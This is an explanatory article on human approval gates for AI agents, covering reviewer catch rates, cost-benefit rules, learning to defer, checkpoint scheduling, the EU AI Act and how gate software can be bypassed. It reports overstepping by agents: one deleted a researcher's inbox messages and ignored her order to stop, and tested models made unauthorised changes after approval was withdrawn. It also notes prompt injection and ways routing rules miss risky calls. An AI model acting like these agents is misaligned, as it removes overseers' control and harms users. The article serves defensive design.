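# Human approval of high-stakes AI agent actions

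## What it means to use a person as the evaluator

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. To call a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and its input values, and ordinary software carries out the request. Some tools only fetch information, such as a database query or a web search. Others act on the world. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives the examples of sending an email and updating a customer record.

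Human approval is a safeguard for AI tools that take actions. The software holds a proposed action at an approval gate, where a person, the reviewer, accepts, edits or refuses it. The model only writes a request for the action, so the software can always pause before executing it. AI companies and government agencies recommend the practice. Its value depends on how often the reviewer recognises a bad action.

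### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and the record so far, then proposes a step. The software runs that step and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats. In the simplest design, as OpenAI describes it, the loop ends when the model replies without calling another tool, or when it hits an error or a turn limit.

Many systems add an evaluator, which is anything that judges the agent's output and returns a verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which one model produces a candidate, an evaluator compares it with explicit criteria and sends back feedback, and the first model tries again until the score passes a threshold or it runs out of attempts. *Loop Engineering*, a practitioner's essay, adds other ways for the loop to stop, including a spending cap, a check for whether attempts have stopped improving,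 and a pause for human approval before any irreversible step.

The loop works the same way when a person is the evaluator. The agent proposes an email, the reviewer refuses it with a note that the amount is wrong, and the agent drafts another. The refusal stops the first email and also informs the next draft. Because the agent can keep trying, the loop tends to find whatever the reviewer will approve, including actions that are still wrong.

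### Programmed checks, models and people

The evaluator can be a programmed check, a language model or a person.

| Evaluator | Cost and speed | What it can judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed check | Almost free, immediate | Anything a rule can state exactly: a format, a spending limit, the contents of a database | Cannot assess meaning; rejects valid work that the rule's author did not foresee |
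| Language model | One or more model calls per verdict | Relevance, tone, faithfulness to a source | Verdicts vary between runs; may share the agent's blind spots |
| Person | Slow and expensive | Intent, context, specialist questions | Scarce; people tire, and experts disagree |

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends grading agents with code wherever that works, with models where it doesn't, and with people sparingly. Langfuse's *Evaluation* notes that code can confirm that a reply contains the word "refund" but cannot tell whether the reply explains the refund policy correctly. A model can try to judge the explanation, and can do so thousands of times without what *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) calls the "bottleneck of human review".

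An agent's work is harder for a model to judge than a single answer. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) warns that a model may return a plausible score without understanding the business policy, the operational risk or the order in which the agent had to use its tools. A person often has context that no system holds. For example, an account manager may know that a client renegotiated a contract by phone yesterday, which neither the agent nor a second model could find out.

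Human review is more expensive than other checks, so designers run the cheaper ones first and keep people for what remains. NUI Lab's *Evaluation*, a page in a catalogue of agent design patterns, presents the cheaper checks as a way to make better use of reviewers' time. The cases that reach a reviewer are therefore harder than average, because the earlier checks have already settled the easy ones.

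### Before the action, after it, or offline

Approval before an action can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a software kit in which the run pauses at the tool call, the application records an approval or a rejection, and the same run then resumes. Review after an action lets the agent work at full speed, but it can only detect and repair damage. Its value depends on whether anyone can undo the action. An administrator can restore a customer record from a backup but can't take back an email that a client has already read. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, presents the choice as a range, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes, perhaps with an audit afterwards.

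Offline graders score test runs to learn how good a system is, and no pending action depends on their verdicts. Most of Anthropic's advice concerns tests of this kind, which developers run without real users. Misjudging one run in two hundred shifts the measured success rate by half a percentage point, whereas wrongly approving a deletion at an approval gate lets the deletion happen. Offline graders can also work in groups, while an approval gate often has only one reviewer, who wants the task finished. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* suggests a consensus vote as a simple way to combine several graders' judgments.

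### An email and a database command

Suppose a customer writes to a company to say that a delivery arrived broken. The company's support agent reads the message, looks up the order, drafts a reply promising a full refund of £240 within five days, and proposes to send it.

A programmed check can compare the recipient's address on this email with the one on the order, confirm that the order exists and that the client paid £240 for it, and hold the email if it promises more than a set amount. An example from the conference organiser AI Engineer tests whether the agent sent an email the user had asked for, and whether a template placeholder remains where the client's first name should be. Anthropic sketches a fuller set of checks for a refund agent, in which code confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less and left the ticket marked as resolved. A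 model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up.

The remaining question is whether the company should make this promise. The policy may exclude damage that the client reports after thirty days, or the client may have asked for a replacement. "Full refund" may or may not include the delivery charge. Someone who knows the policy and the client could settle these points by reading the draft and the correspondence.

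The second case is a write to a live database. An employee asks an agent to clear the test accounts out of the customer table, and the agent proposes this command:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%'`

Code can verify that the command is valid SQL, that it touches only the customer table and that it includes a condition, without which it would delete every row. Code can also count the matching rows before anything runs and block the command if the count exceeds a limit. But if the count is 312, code can't determine whether that is the right number unless someone has already listed the test accounts. The pattern matches every address that contains "test", so the command would also delete a paying customer whose address includes "contest" or "greatest". That would be overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. An `UPDATE` that marks "inactive" customers as closed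 raises the same problem, because somebody has to decide what the employee meant by inactive.

Langfuse divides the work similarly for an agent that answers questions by querying a company's data: code checks the syntax, a model judges whether the query fits the user's intent, and people review a sample to keep the model's judgements calibrated. A bad `DELETE` is more serious than a bad query of that sort because it destroys records instead of producing a wrong answer. The command is also harder to review than the email, because a reviewer can read a wrong promise in the draft but can't see from the command's text which customers it wrongly matches.

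### Counting a reviewer's errors

A reviewer can err by approving a bad proposal or stopping a good one. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 proposals, 20 of them harmful or unauthorised. An edit that removes the harm counts as a stop.

| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer approves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unauthorised proposal | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Acceptable proposal | 49 | 931 | 980 |
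| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- The **catch rate** is the share of harmful or unauthorised proposals that the reviewer stops: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- The **unsafe approval rate** is the share of those same proposals that the reviewer approves: 5 of 20, or 25%. It always equals one minus the catch rate.
- The **false rejection rate** is the share of acceptable proposals that the reviewer refuses: 49 of 980, or 5%.
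- The **base rate** is the share of all proposals that are harmful or unauthorised: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

A single accuracy figure can hide the rate that matters most, which is the share of unacceptable proposals the reviewer catches. This reviewer decides 946 of the 1,000 cases correctly, or 94.6%. Someone who approved everything unread would score 98% and catch no unacceptable proposals. Because unacceptable proposals are rare, 49 of this reviewer's 64 refusals were mistakes, even though the reviewer wrongly refuses only one acceptable proposal in twenty.

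To fill in such a table, somebody has to know, independently of the reviewer, which proposals were harmful. If the reviewer's own verdicts determine which proposals count as harmful, the catch rate is 100% by definition.

### The assumption of a near-perfect reviewer

Much current practice treats a human verdict as close to perfect, assuming that the reviewer's catch rate is near 100% and the false rejection rate is near zero. Few people state this assumption outright. It comes partly from how developers test AI systems and partly from advice on how to deploy them.

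In testing, human grades are the usual reference standard. Anthropic lists "gold standard quality" as a strength of human graders and recommends calibrating model graders against them, but gives no figure for how accurate the human graders are. Langfuse describes human labels as "ground truth" for validating automated evaluators. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model scores items that experts have already labelled. The developers measure how often and how far its scores differ from the experts', count every difference as the model's error, revise the model's instructions, and repeat.

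The accuracy figures in such guides follow the same convention. *The Eval Engineering Lifecycle and How to Implement It*, written by Bhavsar for the software company Splunk, puts model judges at 60–70% accuracy, measured as agreement with human judgement, rising to 90–95% after subject experts refine the criteria. It cites no study for these numbers. OpenAI writes that human judgement provides "the highest quality" and that strong model judges agree with human preferences over 80% of the time, as often as humans agree with each other. It names no source for that figure either. If that figure is right, two people can disagree in nearly one case in five, and when they disagree on a question with a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong. All these figures measure agreement about the quality of outputs, so they are little help in estimating how often a reviewer would catch an error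 such as the wrong rows in a `DELETE`.

Using human judgment as the reference is reasonable for calibrating a model, since the model needs some standard and careful experts are often the best one available. Using it to justify an approval gate goes further, because the gate relies on one person to catch a bad action during a working day, not on people grading examples in an exercise.

Deployment advice often takes that step without comment. OpenAI calls human intervention "a critical safeguard" and recommends it for sensitive or irreversible actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". It sets no such condition on the reviewer's reliability. Government guidance goes further. On 1 May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The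 Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval, and gives deleting critical records as an example of where a checkpoint is needed. It recommends approval by several agents for moderate stakes, and by a person as well for high stakes, which makes the person the final safeguard. The same agencies warn against relying on any single security mechanism, but their section on human approval gives no figure for how often approvers catch a bad action. In August, after an agent behaved in ways nobody intended, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended having a person review and approve agents' actions.

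In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, an operator must prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, a person must authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning, people's responses become training data. A user asked to approve an agent's action now has all three roles at once. Mitchell and colleagues object that developers and policymakers rarely ask whether effective oversight is possible in a given system.

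Some practical guidance does question how reliable the reviewer is. *Loop Engineering* ranks checks by how far a designer can trust them and places "human taste" at the lowest level, alongside a model that judges without a reference answer. IMDA requires approval for much the same actions as the six agencies do, including permanent deletions and outgoing messages. But it warns that reviewers are prone to alert fatigue and to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It therefore advises organisations to audit their reviewers, for instance by tracking how often they reject or change an action, because a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping. A low rate may also mean that the agent seldom proposes bad actions, and an organisation cannot tell which explanation is right without some estimate of how often it does.

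## When a human check is worth its cost: the theory

An approval gate has a cost for every proposal, but the organisation benefits only when the reviewer stops a bad one. Simple algebra shows when the benefit covers the cost, and how much the answer depends on the share of bad proposals the reviewer catches. Older research on when software should ask a person arrives at similar rules, although much of it assumes the person's answer is correct.

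### The basic rule

Consider one class of action, such as emails that promise refunds. Six quantities matter:

- p is the probability that a proposal is harmful or unauthorised (the base rate).
- L is the loss if a harmful proposal runs.
- r is the reviewer's catch rate.
- f is the reviewer's false rejection rate.
- B is the value lost when the reviewer refuses a good action.
- c is the cost of review and delay for each proposal.

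Without a gate, each proposal carries an expected loss of p·L. With a gate, the harmful proposals that the reviewer misses still cost p·(1 − r)·L on average, wrongly refused good ones cost (1 − p)·f·B, and every proposal costs c. Review pays when the total without the gate is the larger one:

p·L > p·(1 − r)·L + (1 − p)·f·B + c

Subtracting p·(1 − r)·L from both sides leaves the rule:

p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

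The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is what the review costs.

Some of these terms are easy to misjudge. The base rate p covers only proposals that get past the earlier checks, so it is usually lower than the agent's own error rate. The cost c includes the reviewer's time, the interruption to other work and the time everyone else spends waiting. B is often less than the full value of the action, because the agent can try again or a person can do the job by hand.

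The catch rate can also be misleading when losses vary in size. Suppose nine bad emails would cost $200 each and a tenth would cost $18,200, for a total of $20,000. A reviewer who stops the nine small ones and misses the large one has a catch rate of 90% but prevents only 9% of the loss. In such cases, r has to be the share of the loss that the reviewer prevents.

Reversibility affects L. If someone can undo the action with probability u at a repair cost R, and otherwise the full harm H follows, then L = u·R + (1 − u)·H. For an email, u is close to zero once the client has read it, though a quick correction may reduce H. For a deletion, u depends on whether there is a recent, working backup and whether anyone notices the missing rows before it expires.

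### The email and the deletion in numbers

Every figure in this table is invented except the catch rate of 0.45, which comes from an experiment described in the section on reviewers' screens and working conditions. The value of L for the deletion is for a case in which nobody can restore the records.

| | Email to a client | Deletion from a live database |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm, p | 0.02 | 0.001 |
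| Loss if it runs, L | $2,000 | $500,000 |
| Review and delay, c | $3 | $20 |
| False rejection rate, f | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Value lost by a wrong refusal, B | $20 | $100 |
| Total cost of review, c + (1 − p)·f·B | $3.98 | $25.00 |
| Loss prevented if r = 1 | $40 | $500 |
| Loss prevented if r = 0.45 | $18 | $225 |
| Expected loss behind the gate if r = 1 | $0 | $0 |
| Expected loss behind the gate if r = 0.45 | $22 | $275 |

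Review saves more than it costs in all four cases. Even the reviewer who misses more than half of the bad proposals prevents $18 of loss per email for about $4, and $225 per deletion for $25. To break even, a reviewer would need to catch only about 10% of the bad emails or 5% of the bad deletions. When mistakes are this expensive, a company can greatly overestimate how many its reviewers catch and still be right to employ them.

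That changes if the company can undo the deletion. Suppose a backup gives a 95% chance of restoring the records at a cost of $5,000. L then falls from $500,000 to $29,750, and the expected loss per deletion without any review falls from $500 to $29.75. A perfect reviewer would still be barely worth the $25, but a reviewer with a catch rate of 0.45 would not, because they would prevent only $13.39 of loss. In this example the backup also reduces the expected loss far more than the weaker reviewer does, who only lowers it from $500 to $275 when the deletion is irreversible.

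### What the agent may do behind the gate

When a company installs a gate, it usually also decides to let the agent do something the company would otherwise forbid. This second decision is much more sensitive to the catch rate than the decision to install the gate.

Suppose a good email from the agent saves $30 of staff time and a good deletion saves $120. With a perfect reviewer, the company gains about $25 on each email and $95 on each deletion after paying for review. With a catch rate of 0.45, it gains only about $3 on each email and loses about $180 on each deletion. The company should then not let the agent handle deletions, unless the employee who would do them by hand also makes expensive mistakes.

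If r = 1, the size of L has no effect on this decision, because no harmful action runs. A company that believes its reviewers are perfect can therefore justify giving the agent access to anything, as long as somebody approves each step. If r is lower, the loss that remains after review grows in proportion to L, and the company should count the extra loss that wider access brings.

The average loss of $275 would also come from rare, large losses. Most deletions would cost nothing, but in about one proposal in 1,800 the reviewer would approve a harmful deletion that costs $500,000. Over 1,000 proposals, the chance of at least one such loss is about 42% if the errors are independent. A small firm that could not survive losing $500,000 has reason to be more cautious than the averages alone would justify.

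### The reject option

Engineers faced a version of this problem with machines that read characters. When a character was unclear, the machine could guess and risk an error, or reject it and leave it for other handling. C. K. Chow studied the optimal rule for rejecting in papers published in 1957 and 1970. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes the framework that grew from this work, in which each rejection has a constant penalty and the machine should answer only when its confidence is at least one minus that penalty.

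That version sets the cost of an error at 1. With costs in dollars, the machine should hand over a case when its probability of error exceeds c/L. The cost rule gives the same threshold when r = 1 and f = 0. The reject option is therefore the special case in which whoever receives the rejected item makes no mistakes, or c already includes the cost of those mistakes. With the invented figures, an email would go to a reviewer under Chow's threshold if its probability of harm exceeded 0.15%. With r = 0.45 and f = 0.05, the threshold rises to about 0.44%.

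Both thresholds depend on an accurate estimate of p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. For an agent, that would mean setting one threshold from its record on emails and another from its record on deletions, since its estimates may be wrong in different ways for the two.

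### When software should ask

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) added the option of asking the user. Its example was LookOut, a program for Microsoft Outlook that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting or see the calendar. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking. Horvitz initially trained its classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

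Horvitz assigned a utility, a number from 0 to 1, to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. The expected utility of acting is the utility of a wanted action times the probability that the user wants it, plus the utility of an unwanted action times the probability that the user doesn't. The same calculation works for doing nothing and for asking, and the program picks the option with the highest result. These utilities are invented:

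| | User wants the action | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the program cannot ask the user, it should act whenever the probability that the user wants the action exceeds 57%, where acting and doing nothing have equal expected utility. If it can ask, it should do nothing when the probability is below 17%, ask when it is between 17% and 87.5%, and act when it is above 87.5%.

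The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before acting. Horvitz also found that people wanted more time to read longer messages before accepting help with the calendar, and he used this to time LookOut's offers. Better timing would lower c for an approval gate.

Asking works well in LookOut because users know whether they want a meeting. An employee asked to approve a `DELETE` knows what she wants but may not see that the command does something else. Asking about an unwanted action is then less useful, because she will sometimes approve it. In the table, asking lowers utility by 0.1 whatever the answer. If she catches only 45% of unwanted actions, the utility of asking about one falls from 0.7 to 0.26 (0.45 × 0.8 − 0.1).

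The range in which the program should ask then shrinks to between 52% and 72%. Above 72%, it should act without asking, since her answer adds too little to justify the interruption. Between 17% and 52%, it should withhold the proposal and do nothing, although it would ask if she were reliable.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that accounts for the expert's mistakes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) credits Madras and colleagues with the original formulation in 2018. The system has a classifier and a rejector, which decides case by case whether the classifier or a human expert should answer.

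In Mozannar and Sontag's version of learning to defer, the system's loss includes the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the cases it hands over. They prove that the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. If consulting the expert carries its own penalty, the expert's probability of being right must exceed the classifier's by at least that penalty. Suppose the classifier is 90% sure of its answer and the expert is right on 85% of such cases. Under Chow's rule with a rejection penalty of 0.05, the system would hand the case over because the classifier's 10% chance of error is above the 5% threshold. Under learning to defer, the system would keep the case because the expert is less likely to be right.

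To train such a system, developers need examples that include the input, the correct answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more label. Training always rewards the correct answer but rewards deferral only when the expert was right. They train the classifier and rejector together so that the classifier can focus on the cases the expert finds hard. In their toy example, the expert classifies a majority group perfectly, while a simple classifier trained on everybody does poorly on both groups. The same classifier does much better if it learns only the minority group and leaves the majority to the expert.

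Mozannar and Sontag also allow for an expert who has information the system lacks, because the rejector needs only an estimate of how often the expert is right on a given kind of case.

A company could use the same approach at an approval gate, but it would need to know how accurate its reviewers are on each type of case, measured on proposals whose correct verdict it had established some other way. Its reviewers might catch nearly every wrong refund amount but hardly any faulty patterns in a `DELETE`, and if the company relied on an average over both, it would send them the wrong cases. An approval gate also differs from these models in that a reviewer responds to an answer the agent has already proposed, while the expert in the models gives their own.

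Most of this work also treats the expert's accuracy as fixed, but Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which it changed over the morning. Specificity, the share of healthy cases the radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. This means that f in the cost rule rose from about 17% to 28%.

Mou and colleagues built a system that considers when in a session a case arrives and how the expert has done so far. They tested it on image labelling with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. The combined accuracy of person and machine was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with a system that ignored time. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, though with 200 answers per person the smallest gain was too uncertain to count. They also found gains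 on chest X-rays and hate speech, again with simulated experts, but for the X-rays they exaggerated the experts' decline to make the methods easier to tell apart.

Most of the improvement came from knowing how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session. Without any feedback on whether the expert had been right, the system lost at most 0.36 points when the expert followed that usual course. A company might therefore gain a good deal just from learning when its reviewers start to miss things. Mou and colleagues' system gives more cases to the machine as the expert tires, but they warn that this reduces human oversight if the machine is wrong. For an irreversible deletion, it may be better to wait until morning for a rested reviewer and accept the higher c.

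### When to check during a long task

The theories described so far concern one decision at a time. But an agent may take dozens of steps before it produces a recognisable result, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) works out when to interrupt such a task so that the user spends as little time on it as possible.

They began by watching eight people use three commercial agents on five tasks, including booking travel, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. In one typical error, the agent's list of actions recorded a click on July 4th while the screenshot showed July 9th. Participants mostly dealt with errors in the same order:

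1. They confirmed whether the result matched what they wanted.
2. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one.
3. They corrected the agent by telling it how to fix that step.
4. They waited while the agent redid the work from there.

The model puts a time on each of these activities. Suppose the user has verified step i and the next check comes at step j. The expected time from step i to the end of the task is:

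T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error) · best(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) · [diagnose(i + 1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + best(m − 1)]

Here best(j) is the shortest expected time from a verified step j to the end. The sum runs over every step m, from i + 1 to j, where the first error could have happened. If there was no error, the user confirms and the task continues from j. If there was an error, the user looks through the steps up to m and explains the fix, the agent repeats steps m to j, and the task continues from the last correct step. An algorithm starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from each position.

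Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose chances of success are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time per step. After a check at step 1, the best schedule has further checks at steps 2, 3 and 5. The best checks are further apart when confirming takes longer, and closer together when diagnosing or redoing takes longer.

They then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, using a simulated agent whose speed and errors they controlled. Each person supervised shopping, image editing and Overcooked tasks of 8 to 16 steps, once with the scheduled checks and once with a check only at the end. The agent's assumed success rate was 87.5% to 93% per step, which gives it about a one in three chance of finishing a whole task without error.

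| | Change in completion time with scheduled checks |
|---|---|
| All tasks | −13.54% (from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds) |
| Shopping | −17.44% |
| Image editing | −7.46% |
| Overcooked | −15.64% |
| Error early in the task | about −29% |
| Error in the middle | about −2% |
| Error late in the task | +4.5% |

Participants confirmed more often but spent 38% less time on each confirmation, since they had fewer steps to think about. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. They tried only these two arrangements. In simulations of 5,000 runs per schedule, the model's schedule was also slightly faster than random checks at any frequency.

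The model assumes that users notice every error. Checking a step always reveals whether the work so far is correct, and the formula has no term for a user who looks at a mistake and approves it. Once the user has verified a step, the model also treats all earlier steps as correct, so the user never goes back to look for a missed error. Yet in 5 of the 40 trials in Zhou and colleagues' own preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error. Two of these trials involved hotel bookings where it was debatable what counted as wrong. In the other three, all in Overcooked, participants saw that the result was odd but couldn't find the step that caused it.

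The main experiment also gave participants more reason to look for errors than most workplaces would, because six of each person's seven trials contained one. A reviewer who sees one bad email in fifty has much less reason to look.

The model accounts only for time, so it is a poor guide for actions that nobody can undo. In a simulated image-editing task of 16 steps, the best schedule had a check at nearly every step when the agent's success rate was 70% or lower, and a single check at the end when it was 99%. A single final check is sensible if the agent can redo any step, but it comes too late to stop an email sent at step 4. Under the cost rule, by contrast, the deletion warrants a check even though 99.9% of such proposals are harmless, because L is so large. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem, mentioning emails to the wrong person and permanently deleted files, but leave mandatory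 checks for high-stakes actions to future work. A designer could combine the two approaches by requiring approval immediately before each irreversible step and using the model to schedule checks on the rest.

### Where the law requires oversight

All of these calculations leave the choice to the organisation, which will tend to count its own losses in L and may overlook harm to other people. The European Union's AI Act removes part of that choice for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text consolidated as at 27 July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

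The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and it leaves room for judgement about costs because oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". But a company can't use its own cost-benefit calculation to decide that a high-risk system needs no oversight.

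These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws in Annex I

Most high-risk systems already in use by the relevant date will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that writes to clients about refunds or deletes test accounts would probably fall outside both annexes, so its owner would still have to decide whether a human check is worth its cost.

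The Act is strictest about remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

The cost rule can also be used to estimate what a second reviewer adds. If two people each catch 45% of bad proposals independently, and either can stop an action, together they catch about 70%. The expected loss remaining after review falls from $275 to about $151 per deletion, a saving well above the $25 cost of the second review. The false rejection rate nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.75%. However, two colleagues who read the same command on the same screen are unlikely to be fully independent. If one overlooks the customer with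 "contest" in her address, the other may well miss her too.

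## How an action reaches a reviewer and then runs

The software behind an approval gate has to select which actions a person should review, hold them until the reviewer decides, and then run what the reviewer approved. Any of these steps can fail even if the reviewer judges every request correctly.

### One email and one deletion, step by step

The refund email and the `DELETE` command from the earlier examples would go through the same six steps. Many of the details below come from the documentation of two software kits for building agents, one by LangChain and one by OpenAI.

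1. The software intercepts the tool call. The model has written a request to run `send_email` with a recipient, subject and body, or to run `execute_sql` with the `DELETE` command as its input. Neither tool has started yet.
2. A routing rule decides whether to run the call, block it or send it to a reviewer. The email promises money and the command destroys records, so both go to a reviewer.
3. The software pauses the run and saves its state, including the conversation so far and the pending call. As OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains, a developer can store this state in a database and reload it later in a different process. Nothing has to keep running while the reviewer is at lunch.
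4. The software sends the request to a suitable reviewer. The support lead receives the draft email with the client's message and the order. The owner of the customer table receives the command and the number of rows it matches, which is 312.
5. The reviewer approves, edits or refuses, and the software records the decision. Sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* stores the verdict, who gave it, when and why.
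6. The run resumes. After an approval or an edit, the software executes the call and gives the model the result. After a refusal, the tool doesn't run and the model receives the reviewer's reason instead. Its next attempt goes through the gate again.

When LangChain's software resumes after a pause for approval, it restarts the whole block of code that contained the pause instead of continuing from the line where it stopped. Any code in that block before the pause therefore runs twice. If that code had already entered the refund in the company's accounts, the restart would enter a second one. LangChain advises developers to put such steps after the pause or make them safe to repeat.

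A routing rule that examines a call's inputs runs again when the agent resumes. If the call no longer needs review under the rule, LangChain's software runs the tool and ignores the reviewer's answer, even a refusal. For example, a rule might require review when a deletion matches more than 300 rows. The reviewer refuses to delete 312 rows, but a colleague removes 20 of them before the agent resumes. The deletion now matches 292 rows, so it runs despite the refusal. To avoid this, the rule must give the same result both times, for example by using the count saved at the pause.

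Besides approving, editing or refusing an action, a reviewer in LangChain can choose "respond", an option meant for tools that ask the user a question. The model receives the response as the result of a successful call. If a reviewer types "don't send this" in that field, the email isn't sent, but the agent may carry on as if the client had received it.

### Why "confirm first" is not a gate

An agent may ignore "confirm with me before acting" in its instructions, even though writing that would be the easier way to require approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who gave an open-source agent this instruction. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

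An instruction to request approval is only part of the text the model works from. The model may fail to follow it in a long conversation or treat an earlier "yes" as covering a later action. It may also follow contrary instructions hidden in an email or web page, an attack known as prompt injection. If the model doesn't request approval, nothing else stops the tool from running, whereas a gate in code holds the call regardless of what the model has written.

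Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, along with five commercial agents. They classified systems that rely on "best-effort compliance from the agent" as having no known enforcement. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 5 of 14 policy mechanisms in production systems depended on the model following its instructions, compared with none of 13 in academic papers.

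Capable models often follow a rule in their instructions, provided they know the relevant facts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested agents on 18 tasks. Their instructions allowed a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind that approval, still held. Partway through, the experimenter withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions.

| Model | Unauthorised changes without a notice | Unauthorised changes after a notice |
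|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

Without a notice, the agents could not discover some of these changes, but their tools could have revealed 14 of the 36. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of those 14 cases, and Sonnet 5.5 in nine. A gate that checked the approval at the time of each write let no unauthorised write through, because it applied the rule itself rather than relying on the model to check.

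The gate also has to cover every route to the tool. In OpenAI's kit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the last. A deletion by an agent in the middle would bypass both, so OpenAI recommends placing the check next to the tool that causes the effect. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends enforcing the rules at a gateway between the agent and its tools.

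### Routing by tool or by argument

The simplest routing rule is a list of tools. In *Human-in-the-loop for every write tool*, a software vendor's blog post, Chi suggests sorting tools by verb, so that those that get, list or search can run freely and those that send, update or delete need a person's approval. This rule is easy to read, and it routes a given tool the same way every time. But a tool like `execute_sql` can either count rows or delete them, so a company that routes by tool must either review every harmless query or let deletions run without review.

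A rule can also depend on the call's arguments, the input values the model has filled in. These separate routine calls from risky ones far better than the tool's name does. Chi's example lets emails go out to the company's own domain but requires approval if a recipient is outside it. For a database command, the rule can depend on the number of matching rows.

Rules that check an action's arguments can miss cases their author didn't foresee. An example in OpenAI's documentation requires approval when an email's subject line contains "refund". Under that rule, the support agent could title its email "Your damaged delivery", promise £240 in the body, and send it without review. Adding more conditions helps, but *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that very fine categories become a burden to keep up to date, while coarse ones block safe actions.

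### Routing by consequence

Yan grouped agent actions into four plain-language categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Most users can decide whether an agent may delete things, even if they don't know what `execute_sql` does. For each category, the user sets a standing rule in advance to allow the action, ask each time, or never allow it. One rule covers many tools, including those the agent discovers later.

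AWS classifies actions by impact and reversibility instead. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions run too, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. This scheme is close to the cost rule in the previous section, since impact and reversibility largely determine the loss L.

Either scheme depends on putting each action in the right category. Yan had a language model categorise 538 tools by reading each one's name, description and input format. The tools came from 36 servers that used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for services to offer tools to agents. Three human annotators independently labelled 120 of the tools, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test the model.

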